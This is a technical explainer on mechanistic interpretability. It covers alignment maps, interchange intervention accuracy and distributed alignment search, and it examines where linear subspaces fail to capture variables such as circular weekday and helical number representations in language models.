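# Learned invertible maps between neural activity and interpretable variables, and the limits of linear subspaces

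## What it means to match a network's activity to an algorithm

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain trained neural networks through their internal computation as well as their outputs. One family of methods starts with the hypothesis that a network solves its task by a certain algorithm with certain intermediate steps. Researchers look for those steps by fitting an invertible function, called an alignment map, that rewrites the network's internal activity in new coordinates. They then change some of the coordinates and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Most of the maps in use are linear, but the underlying theory also allows nonlinear maps, and the choice between them matters a great deal.

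Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers from the layer before and produces another list, with one number (an activation) per neuron. The list a layer produces for one input is called a hidden state. A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, so each of its hidden states belongs to one layer and one token position. Researchers can read and overwrite every activation, but it is difficult to work out what the activations represent.

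In this literature, an algorithm is a causal model of the computation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a directed graph without loops. Input nodes hold the input, output nodes hold the answer, and inner nodes hold the intermediate quantities, called causal variables. Each causal variable has a rule that gives its value from the nodes that feed into it, so we can force a node to a different value and recompute the nodes that depend on it.

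### One task, several algorithms

The standard example is hierarchical equality. The input is four objects, and the correct output is (x1==x2)==(x3==x4), which is true if both pairs match or neither does. Premack introduced a task of this kind in 1983 to study reasoning about relations between relations. Humans and chimpanzees have succeeded at it, but pigeons so far have not.

In the input (a,a,b,c), where different letters are different objects, the left pair matches and the right pair does not, so the output is false. A natural algorithm computes the left equality, then the right equality, then compares the two. Sutter and colleagues also consider two other algorithms. One computes only the left equality as an intermediate step and does everything else at the end. The other only copies the first object as its intermediate step. All three give the right output on every input, so a researcher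 cannot tell from a network's correct answers which algorithm it follows, or whether it computes "the first two inputs are equal" at any point.

### Reading a variable out

One way to look for the left equality is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the variable's value from the hidden state. A linear probe does this by multiplying the hidden state by a learned matrix and adding a constant. If the probe is nearly always right, the hidden state carries the information, but the network may not have computed the equality. The hidden state may only hold copies of x1 and x2, and a flexible enough probe can compare them itself. Even a network that does compute the equality may not use it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer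 uses.

This happens in practice. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image network to count black shapes until it made no errors. In the final layers, a linear probe on an image patch containing a shape recovered the total count with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that patch's activations with those from an image with a different count did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, yet transplanting a patch's activations could flip the answer from one to two. The evidence comes from one small model and 20 pairs of images, but it shows both that decodable information may not affect the answer and that activations can affect the answer when the count is hard to decode from them.

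Language models give similar results. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes a 2021 finding by Ravichander and colleagues that a probe can accurately predict a property the model does not need for its task. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) used a task with about 50 candidate answers and found that when the model answered incorrectly, a linear probe recovered the right answer 74% of the time.

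Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by breaking the model's activations into thousands of features and deleting some of them. Deleting features that both the probe and the model's output depended on flipped 13% to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, depending on how many they deleted. Deleting features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped about 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. The gap was narrower, 12% against 8.5%, on statements that had not been used to choose the features. So the features a probe relies on can affect the model's answers, but they are a poor guide to the features the model relies on.

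For this reason, researchers intervene by altering the hidden state, then let the network continue and observe its output. One such method is amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021. The researcher deletes the direction in the hidden state that a probe reads and measures how far performance drops. A drop suggests that the network was using the information, unless the deletion also damaged something else. If performance does not drop, the network may still have been using the information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere. Deletion is also an awkward way to test whether a network follows an algorithm. For example, the last step of hierarchical equality compares two truth values, and its rule does not define a result when one is missing.

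### Swapping a value between two inputs

An interchange intervention replaces the value instead of deleting it. The researcher chooses a base input, whose run is altered, and a source input, which supplies the new value. Suppose the base is (a,a,b,c) and the source is (d,e,f,f). In the base, the left equality is true and the right equality is false, so the output is false. In the source, the left equality is false. If the researcher puts that value into the base's run of the algorithm, the last step compares false with false, and the output becomes true. Neither input produces this predicted output without the swap, because the source's own output is also false.

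The researcher then does the same to the network. The researcher runs it on both inputs, copies the part of the source's hidden state that supposedly carries the left equality over the same part of the base's hidden state, and lets the base run continue. If the output is true, the network has behaved like the algorithm on this pair.

A single pair of base and source inputs proves little, because swapping in the right equality, which is true in the source, would also change the output to true. Other sources distinguish the possibilities. The table keeps (a,a,b,c) as the base and gives the expected output if the swapped part of the hidden state carries the quantity named at the top of each column.

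| Source | Left equality | Right equality | First object | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (d,e,f,f) | true | true | true | false |
| (d,e,f,g) | true | false | true | true |
| (d,d,f,g) | false | false | true | false |
| (d,d,f,f) | false | true | true | true |

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output equals the algorithm's output under the same swap. Suppose the hypothesis is that some neurons carry the left equality. If they do, all four outputs agree with the left-equality column and IIA is 100%. If they carry the right equality instead, two of the four agree and IIA is 50%. Swapping the whole hidden state also gives 50% here, as does a swap with no effect, which leaves the output false in every row. The baseline for a task with two balanced outputs is therefore 50%. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023)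 add in *Causal Abstraction* that IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy when base and source are the same input, because such a swap changes nothing.

### Separate neurons, or separate coordinates

In the simplest case, each causal variable has its own neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small network of this kind, with hand-chosen weights and inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its first layer has four neurons, which hold x1−x2, x2−x1, x3−x4 and x4−x3, with negative results set to zero. The first two neurons are both zero exactly when x1 = x2, and the last two are both zero exactly when x3 = x4. The later layers compare the two groups.

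The base (1,1,0,1) and the source (0,1,0,0) have the same pattern of equalities as (a,a,b,c) and (d,e,f,f). Their hidden states are (0,0,0,1) and (0,1,0,0). Replacing the first two neurons of the base with those of the source gives (0,1,0,1). Both groups now register a difference, so the output is true, which matches the algorithm's output. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of this network, with the neurons divided into non-overlapping groups, one per variable, and possibly some left over.

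Training seldom separates variables by neuron this neatly. Suppose another layer in the network mixes the second and fourth neurons, storing their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, and the following layer unmixes them. The network gives the same outputs as before, but the base's hidden state is now (0, 0.71, 0, −0.71) and the source's is (0, 0.71, 0, 0.71). These differ only in the last neuron, so copying that neuron from the source to the base reproduces the source's entire hidden state, with output false, and copying any of the others changes nothing. No choice of neurons turns the output to true, even though the following layer still recovers the left equality and uses it.

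The remedy is to change coordinates before swapping. An alignment map φ is a bijection from hidden states to lists of new coordinates of the same length: every hidden state has exactly one list, and every list leads back to exactly one hidden state. The researcher assigns some of the coordinates to each causal variable and may leave others unassigned. An interchange intervention then takes four steps:

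1. Encode both hidden states, giving φ(h_base) and φ(h_source).
2. In φ(h_base), replace the coordinates assigned to the variable with the same coordinates of φ(h_source).
3. Decode the result with φ⁻¹ to get an ordinary hidden state.
4. Put that hidden state into the base's run and let the network continue.

For the mixed network, we choose φ to undo the mixing. The encoded states are again (0,0,0,1) and (0,1,0,0). Replacing the first two coordinates of the first state with those of the second gives (0,1,0,1), which decodes to (0, 1.41, 0, 0). The following layer unmixes this, and the output is true. The algorithm is a distributed abstraction of the network, meaning that its variables occupy separate coordinates after φ, whether or not they occupy separate neurons. When φ is the identity, a distributed abstraction is a constructive one.

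In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on hierarchical equality and searched its first layer for the two equalities. The best grouping of neurons they found reached an IIA of 60%. After they rotated the hidden state, using a rotation fitted by gradient descent, IIA reached 100%.

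### What a match amounts to

Causal abstraction is the general relation behind these tests. It needs a function τ that translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a function ω that translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm abstracts the network if, for every intervention i in the domain of ω,

τ(network's state under i) = algorithm's state under ω(i).

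Intervening on the network and then translating its state into the algorithm's variables must give the same result as intervening on the algorithm directly. This condition either holds or fails, whereas interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is a matter of degree. IIA is also a weaker test, because it compares only final outputs and not the intermediate states.

The phrase "every intervention" also needs a limit. If a researcher sets a neuron to 1,000, or to another value that no input produces, there may be no sensible way to say whether the left equality is true or false. Most studies therefore test what Sutter and colleagues call input-restricted distributed abstraction, in which each swapped value must come from running the network on some input, possibly with other such swaps already in place. With three possible shapes for each object, there are 81 inputs. That makes 6,561 pairs of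 base and source for a swap of one variable, and 531,441 combinations when two sources each supply one variable. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues checked by computer that a hand-built network matches the algorithm on all of these. When the objects are vectors of real numbers, researchers have to test a sample of the combinations instead.

Even with this restriction, where each part of the altered hidden state comes from a real run, there may be no input that produces the whole state. In the example above, the input (0,1,0,1) does produce the altered state (0,1,0,1). In a larger network, a swap can create a hidden state unlike any that an input would produce, and the response to it may be poor evidence of how the network normally works.

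### Which functions may φ be?

So far the alignment map has only corrected an inconvenient choice of coordinates, but it can do more. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit for hierarchical equality with two units in its middle layer. D1 records whether the left pair is equal, and D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The output copies D2, and D1 has no effect on it. With (a,a,b,c) as base and (d,e,f,f) as source, swapping D1 changes it from true to false but leaves the output false. The same swap in the algorithm would make the output true, so the circuit doesn't seem to implement the algorithm.

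Now let φ keep D1 and replace D2 with the comparison D1==D2, which equals the right equality. This is invertible, because comparing the new coordinate with D1 gives D2 back. The base becomes (true, false), and swapping in the source's left equality gives (false, false). Decoding compares the two values and sets D2 to true, so the output is true. The output matches the algorithm's for every base and source, so IIA is 100%. However, the comparison of the two equalities takes place inside φ⁻¹. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to count even this as implementing the algorithm in a minimal sense, but they grant that such a claim may explain little.

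A map restricted to single neurons misses the left equality that the mixed network uses, while a map that can compare its own coordinates finds a working left equality even in a circuit that never uses one. The definition of distributed abstraction allows both maps because it only requires φ to be a bijection. Rotations, other linear maps, and nonlinear maps of every size lie between these extremes, and a researcher has to decide which of them φ may be before a high IIA can count as evidence about the network.

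## Linear alignment maps and the hypothesis behind them

In most studies φ is a rotation. It multiplies the hidden state by an orthogonal matrix R, whose rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so lengths and angles stay the same. (R may also include a reflection, which makes no difference here.) Each new coordinate measures how far the hidden state extends along one row of R. There are infinitely many rotations, so researchers search for a good one by gradient descent, using distributed alignment search (DAS). Geiger and colleagues released DAS as a preprint in 2023 and published it in 2024.

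### How DAS works

Before training, the researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer, and the number of coordinates to assign to each causal variable. In a language model, the researcher also chooses a token position. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a base and a source, and swap one variable's value in the algorithm. The algorithm's output is the target.
2. Make the same swap in the network, encoding with R and decoding with its inverse.
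3. Note the probability p that the network then gives to the target.
4. Compute the cross-entropy loss, −ln p. It is 0.11 if p is 0.9, and 2.3 if p is 0.1.
5. Adjust R slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, keeping it orthogonal. The network's own weights never change.

DAS minimises this loss instead of maximising IIA directly because IIA only counts matching outputs, and a small change to R usually leaves that count unchanged. After training, the researcher measures IIA, ideally on new pairs of inputs.

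The swap has a simpler form. Let h_b and h_s be the hidden states of the base and the source, and let D be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate to swap and a 0 for each of the others. The inverse of an orthogonal matrix is its transpose, so the altered hidden state is

h' = Rᵀ[(I − D)R h_b + D R h_s] = h_b + P(h_s − h_b), where P = RᵀDR.

P is the orthogonal projection onto the subspace that the swapped coordinates span. We take the difference between the two hidden states, keep only the part that lies in this subspace, and add that part to the base hidden state.

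For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, the base's hidden state is (3,1), the source's is (−2,0), and the variable lies along the direction (1,1)/√2. The source minus the base is (−5,−1), and its projection onto that direction is (−3,−3). Adding this projection to the base gives (0,−2). The two neurons now sum to −2, as in the source, while the first still exceeds the second by 2, as in the base.

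The formula also shows that two rotations produce exactly the same swaps if they assign the same subspace to a variable, whatever axes they use within it. Finding a two-dimensional subspace in a layer of 512 neurons therefore takes only roughly 1,000 learned numbers, instead of the 262,144 in the full matrix.

### The first experiments

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on hierarchical equality. They trained a three-layer network on 1.92 million examples, representing each object as a random vector, until the network made no errors even on objects it had never seen. They then fitted rotations for each of the three algorithms described earlier, using 640,000 swap examples per algorithm. The table gives the IIA for a network with 16 neurons per layer and eight coordinates per variable.

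| Intermediate variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Left equality only | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| First object | 52% | 53% | 51% |

These are the best of three runs, scored on the data used to fit the rotations. In layer 1, smaller subspaces did nearly as well for the two equalities, scoring 88% with one coordinate per variable and 97% with two. Scores may be low in later layers because the network had already begun to merge the equalities into its answer.

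The team's 60% without a rotation came from a search over blocks of adjacent neurons. When they instead replaced each coordinate of the best learned rotation with a closely matching neuron, IIA was 73%. The rotation still had a clear advantage, but part of the original gap came from a weak search.

They also tested whether the subspace for the left equality merely held copies of the objects. They froze the first rotation and trained a second one inside the subspace to find the first object's identity. The second rotation reached only 51%, which suggests that the network had stored the equality itself.

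The same test gave a different answer for BERT, a language model that the team trained further to judge whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences differed in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", but adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction of the implication. The hypothesised algorithm had one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. In layer 9, with 256 of the 768 coordinates for each variable, IIA was 100%. Matching neurons to the rotation's coordinates gave only 51%. (The paper also lists scores for a search over blocks of neurons, but they are identical to those for the equality network in every cell, which looks like a copying error.)

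However, a second rotation inside the subspace for word implication found the identity of a single word with an IIA of 98%. The subspace held the two words, and later layers could compute the relation from them, so the perfect IIA did not prove that BERT had computed the relation by layer 9. A subspace can pass this test by holding the information needed to compute a variable, even if it does not hold the variable itself.

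Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained equality networks, which performed at chance. Training the rotation did not raise IIA in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They took these results as a sign that DAS cannot create entirely new behaviour from random structure. That is fair for the small networks, but the large ones show that even a rotation can raise IIA on random weights when the hidden layer has enough directions.

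### Learning the number of coordinates

DAS cannot learn the number of coordinates by gradient descent, because that number must be whole. Trying every possible number for a layer of 1,024 neurons would take 1,024 separate runs. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) removed this search with Boundless DAS, a version that learns where each variable's block of coordinates begins and ends.

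It does this by allowing partial swaps. Coordinate i of the altered state is (1 − mᵢ) times the base's value plus mᵢ times the source's value. The weight is

mᵢ = σ((i − b₁)/β) × σ((b₂ − i)/β),

where b₁ and b₂ are the learned boundaries, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the boundaries are 2.5 and 5.5. When β is 1, coordinate 4 has a weight of 0.67, and coordinate 2, just outside the block, still has 0.37. When β is 0.1, the weights are almost exactly 1 and 0.01. Training starts with a large β, so that gradients can move the boundaries, and gradually lowers it. For the final evaluation, the researchers round every weight to 0 or 1.

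Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and Alpaca had to say whether the amount fell within the range. It was right 85% of the time. The researchers compared four algorithms, reporting the highest IIA at any layer and token position:

| Intermediate variables | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
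|---|---|---|
| Is the amount above the lower limit? | 90% | about 50% |
| Is it above the lower limit, and is it below the upper limit? | 86% | about 50% |
| Midpoint of the range | 70% | about 60% |
| The range itself | 72% | about 60% |

The first two algorithms fit much better than the others. IIA can exceed the model's own accuracy because a swap sometimes corrects a mistake. The rotations also worked in settings the team had not fitted them to. A rotation trained on the range $5.49 to $8.49 scored 95% on the range $2.51 to $5.51. IIA was 83% both when the team put unrelated text before the prompt and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No".

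That kind of transfer was a useful check. On a randomly initialised model of the same size, Boundless DAS reached an IIA of up to 69%, though always giving the most common answer would score 66%. It could even find a subspace that pushed the model towards answering "dog" and "give". But the IIA on the yes-or-no task fell to 0% in every transfer test and when the team applied the rotation to a second random model.

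In the successful runs on Alpaca, each variable took up 5% to 10% of the hidden state, or roughly 200 to 400 coordinates. That is a large subspace for a variable with only two values, and far more than the single direction per concept that is often assumed.

### What the linear representation hypothesis claims

Researchers expect rotations to work because of the linear representation hypothesis, which Sutter and colleagues define as the claim that networks encode information in linear subspaces of their hidden states. Other writers mean something narrower or stronger by it. According to the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, "linear representation" has at least three meanings in the literature. For alignment maps, we need to separate several claims.

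The narrowest hypothesis is that each variable has its own neurons, in which case no rotation is necessary. Some individual neurons do carry meaningful information, but a neuron that tracks a variable may not control it. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained a 20-neuron recurrent network to count. Such a network reads tokens one at a time and updates its hidden state at each step. Two of its neurons closely followed the count, but swapping both gave an IIA of only 40%. Swapping a single coordinate learned by a linear map gave 83%.

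A looser claim is that each variable has a single direction, and its value depends on how far the hidden state extends along that direction. This corresponds to DAS with one coordinate per variable. Some variables need more than one coordinate. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) cites work by Shai and colleagues on a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that represents next-token probabilities in a fractal pattern spanning several dimensions. DAS can handle such cases if the researcher assigns enough coordinates. For example, if a variable's values lie on a circle, the circle fits in a plane, so swapping two coordinates transfers the whole value.

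The remaining claim concerns how features combine. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah admits that the team's earlier definition had conflated two ideas: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Linearity here means that when several features are present, their vectors add, and that when a feature becomes more intense, its vector grows longer but keeps its direction. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) similarly describes each layer's activity as a weighted sum of feature vectors. Olah considers linearity much more fundamental than one-dimensionality. Most interpretability methods could adapt to multidimensional features with little change, but many basic questions would reopen if features did not add or scale in this way.

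A high IIA from DAS supports the claim about subspaces, but it provides little evidence about addition and scaling. Any hidden state is the sum of its parts inside and outside a given subspace, whatever the network does. Because each swapped value comes from a real input, DAS also never tests what happens when a researcher doubles the value.

*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an Alignment Forum post, describes the linear representation hypothesis as a claim about many of a network's variables, which leaves room for exceptions. A successful DAS experiment is evidence about the variable it tested, but it does not show that other variables are linear.

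*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) describes superposition, in which a layer stores far more features than it has neurons. A space with 1,000 dimensions has only 1,000 perpendicular directions, so features in superposition can't all be perpendicular to each other. A researcher can still study one or two of them at a time, but may not be able to use a rotation to swap one without changing others.

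### Rotations and general linear maps

To see why, suppose that a network with two neurons stores a count c along the direction (1,0) and another quantity q along (1,1). Its hidden state is c(1,0) + q(1,1), so the first neuron holds c + q and the second holds q. In the base (3,1), c is 2 and q is 1. In the source (−2,0), c is −2 and q is 0. Correctly swapping the source's count into the base would give c = −2 and q = 1, which is the hidden state (−1,1).

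No rotation can do this. To keep q unchanged, the swap must change only the first neuron, and with a rotation, such a swap copies that neuron's whole value from the source. The result is (−2,1), where the count c is −3. A general linear map can use any invertible matrix W in place of R, so its first coordinate can be the first neuron minus the second, which is c. Swapping that coordinate gives (−1,1).

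For a general linear map, the swap becomes h' = h_b + W⁻¹DW(h_s − h_b). Unlike a rotation, W can stretch and skew the hidden state. Stretching a coordinate has no effect on swaps within one network, because W⁻¹ reverses it. Skewing does affect them, because it lets the researcher choose the subspace to change separately from the subspace that stays fixed. With a rotation, the fixed subspace is always everything perpendicular to the one being changed. In two dimensions, with one coordinate swapped, a rotation has one angle to fit and a general linear map has two.

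Grant and colleagues turned to general linear maps after rotations failed on one of their counting tasks. Their networks read between 1 and 20 object tokens, then a trigger token, and had to produce as many response tokens as there were object tokens. One version of the task used different tokens for objects and responses, while the other, called Same-Object, used a single token for both. The researchers compared two programs. The Up-Down program keeps a variable for the current phase and one count, which rises while the network reads and falls while it responds. The Up-Up program keeps separate counts of objects and responses, and stops when they are equal.

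When the tokens differed, rotations matched the recurrent networks to Up-Down better than to Up-Up. On Same-Object, rotations matched GRUs, a type of recurrent network, poorly to both programs. Even a program the researchers designed to describe these GRUs more closely reached an IIA of only 58%. With general linear maps, the IIA was above 95% for both Up-Down and Up-Up.

The two programs count differently, so the result gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Grant and colleagues suggest that the result arises because the single count in Up-Down equals the object count minus the response count in Up-Up, and a linear map can do the subtraction. This is a mild version of the problem with D1 and D2, where the map performed a comparison that the circuit did not. The researchers therefore conclude only that a linear map can recover separate variables for count and phase from the Same-Object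 networks and use them to control the output, not that the networks themselves have such variables. These maps cannot fit every program well. With another program, they reached 72% when the tokens differed and 89% on Same-Object.

Some later work uses general linear maps from the start. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, define DAS with any invertible W. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, instead rotate the whole hidden state, apply an invertible 2×2 matrix to the first two coordinates, and swap one of these. They present this map as only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It fits two tasks on which rotations do poorly, though they argue that the variables it finds are spurious. But when only one coordinate is swapped, these maps can make every swap that a general linear map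 can. Such a swap measures the hidden state along one direction and changes it along another, and a rotation can always bring the plane containing both directions into the first two coordinates.

### Comparing two networks

The same technique can compare networks. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) learns one map for each network, takes a variable's coordinates from a source run in one network, and inserts them into a base run in another. Training includes swaps in both directions and swaps within each network. If the receiving network then behaves as expected for the swapped value, the two networks represent that value interchangeably. Comparing ten networks in every direction takes ten maps with this method and 90 with model stitching, an older method that learns a separate map from one network's hidden states to another's.

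The method's definition allows any invertible map, but Grant's experiments use only rotations multiplied by a single number. That number would cancel out within one network, but it matters between networks because one may store the same count on a larger scale than the other.

Grant found that recurrent networks trained on the same counting task from different random starting points could exchange hidden states. Swaps between a recurrent network and a small transformer mostly failed, even though their hidden states scored as fairly similar on two standard correlation-based measures. Earlier experiments had shown that such transformers recompute the count from the input tokens at every step, so they have no stored running count that a swap could replace.

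## Variables that a linear subspace misses or misdescribes

Linear alignment maps can fail in two ways. In the milder case, a variable has its own linear subspace, but its values lie on a curve within it, such as a circle. Swapping the whole subspace between two inputs still works, but moving in a straight line from one value to another leaves the curve and passes through hidden states that may not correspond to any value. In the more serious case, every linear subspace that contains the variable also contains others, so neither a rotation nor a general linear map can swap it alone. Researchers have found many such curves in pretrained language models. The clearest example of the more serious failure comes from small recurrent networks trained to repeat a list.

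### Days and months on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around one circle and the months in order around another. The researchers found these circles with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They grouped directions that pointed in similar ways, then plotted what each group reconstructed.

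Representing the days of the week on a circle takes two coordinates. Suppose Monday is at (1, 0) and each day is 51.4 degrees after the last, so Wednesday is at (−0.22, 0.97). Copying only the first coordinate from Wednesday to Monday gives (−0.22, 0), which is near the centre and far from every day. Copying both coordinates gives Wednesday exactly. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday has the same problem as the partial copy, since it is also 0.22 from the centre.

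The researchers also define a feature as needing several dimensions if no rotation and shift can split it into parts that are statistically independent or parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, and separate directions for different breeds of dog might never be active together. A circle can't be split in either way. Its coordinates are dependent, for example, because when the first is 1, the second has to be 0.

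To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the arithmetic. For the two larger models, the researchers fitted a circle at the token naming the day or month, moved the hidden state to the point for a different day or month, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire hidden state. Tests with points inside and outside the circle showed that Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

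Unlike in an interchange intervention, the researchers inserted a calculated point instead of part of a source's hidden state, and they overwrote the rest of the base's hidden state in case it held backup copies of the day. The experiment shows that the circle is enough to encode the day, but not that swapping its plane alone would change the answer. Intervening on the circle usually worked better than swapping the five directions along which the hidden states varied most, but the comparison was biased towards the circle because that swap left any backup copies in place.

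### Numbers on a helix

Numbers have a more elaborate shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums a + b, with both numbers between 0 and 99. They modelled the hidden state for a number a as

h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), cos(2πa/T₂), sin(2πa/T₂), …],

with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The result is a generalised helix, which combines one straight coordinate with four circles. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 share a point, so that circle gives the last digit. The circle with period 2 separates odd from even. C is an ordinary matrix, fitted by regression, so the whole curve lies in a linear subspace of at most nine dimensions.

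Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the formula by running the model on a different sum, a′ + b, and replacing the hidden state at a′ with the formula's prediction for a. They measured how much this raised the model's score for the answer to a + b. For comparison, they inserted the real hidden state for a, only its components along the nine main directions of variation, or a nine-term polynomial in a. The table gives the largest rise at any layer.

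| Task | Real hidden state | Nine main directions | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

The helix does well on addition and subtraction. On three of the other tasks it does worse than the nine main directions, so the hidden states probably contain structure that the formula leaves out. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula is not so flexible that it would fit any data.

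A network that represents numbers as angles on a circle could also add them by adding the angles. Since cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, a network that can multiply coordinates can find the point for a + b from the points for a and b. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J does something like this. In their account, attention heads, which move information between tokens, bring both helices to the last token. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately, then build the helix for a + b, and later layers use it to produce the answer.

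A linear alignment map with enough coordinates can capture the helix, as it can the circle, although Kantamneni and Tegmark count the helix as evidence against the strongest form of the linear representation hypothesis.

### Months by way of base 10

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in an ordinary sum, and then converting 14 into February. The circle of months suggests that the model would instead turn halfway round it.

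They found this by using DAS, which learns linear maps, to look for three variables at the last token: the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. They did the same for weekdays, hours and plain addition, training a separate map for each. For the three calendar and clock tasks, IIA for both inputs was above 95% just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after it, IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, while the answer became easy to swap. The subspaces for months and weekdays used eight of the 4,096 coordinates.

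Because the pattern was similar for every task, Feucht and colleagues tried swaps between tasks. They inserted the answer from "6+8=" into a question about months, expecting February. These swaps gave the expected result at least 40% of the time on all three tasks, and for months they worked about as often as the model normally answers correctly. They also inserted the answer from a question about months into a plain sum. The output was the expected number in over 60% of cases, counting outputs that were 100 too high, and it was never a month. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but they produced different numbers. Even when the model got the month wrong, the swap produced the correct sum 63% of the time.

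The sums lie on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, much like Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix, rather than on a circle of 12 months. Feucht and colleagues found that 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18's MLP, perform most of the addition in that layer. Switching off these neurons cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that MLP cut it only to 86%.

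This is consistent with the earlier experiments on circles, which changed the hidden state at the token naming the day or month. Feucht and colleagues also found the circle there. But at the last token, where the model does the addition, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. The circle seems to represent the input, and later the output, while the model uses something else for the calculation in between. They studied only one model in depth, so other models may add months differently. Still, the result is a reason not to infer an algorithm from a shape. The linear maps found the relevant variables without any information about curves.

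### Moving along the curve

In steering, a researcher pushes a hidden state gradually to change the output, so the intermediate states matter, whereas an interchange intervention skips them by jumping from one real value to another. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares steering along a straight line with steering along a fitted curve, or manifold.

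They worked mostly with layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B and with questions whose answers were weekdays, months, letters or ages. For each answer they averaged the hidden states, then drew a smooth curve through the averages in order. On the way from Monday to Thursday along this curve, the output moved through Tuesday and Wednesday. On a straight line, the probability jumped between days that are not next to each other. The researchers then measured how far the output probabilities strayed, over the whole path, from those the model normally produces:

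| Answers | Straight line | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curve has a built-in advantage here. It passes through the average hidden state for every answer along the way, so we would expect it to produce the usual outputs at those points. A second test is more informative. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a natural sequence of outputs and searched for hidden states that would produce it, without telling the search about the curve. The resulting path followed the curve better than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. (An R² of 1 would be a perfect match.)

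The method can also handle two variables at once. When the prompt taught the model a 5 × 5 grid of arbitrary words, steering along a fitted surface changed either the row or the column with little effect on the other. But in all of these experiments, the researchers changed the output directly. They list intermediate variables, which alignment maps are meant for, as future work.

It is also unclear whether the parts of the circle between the days mean anything. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) repeated the weekday experiment in Llama 3.1 8B but steered at layer 2, long before the output. The model's behaviour now changed in steps, barely moving near each day and shifting quickly between days, as if the model had seven separate states that happened to lie in a circle.

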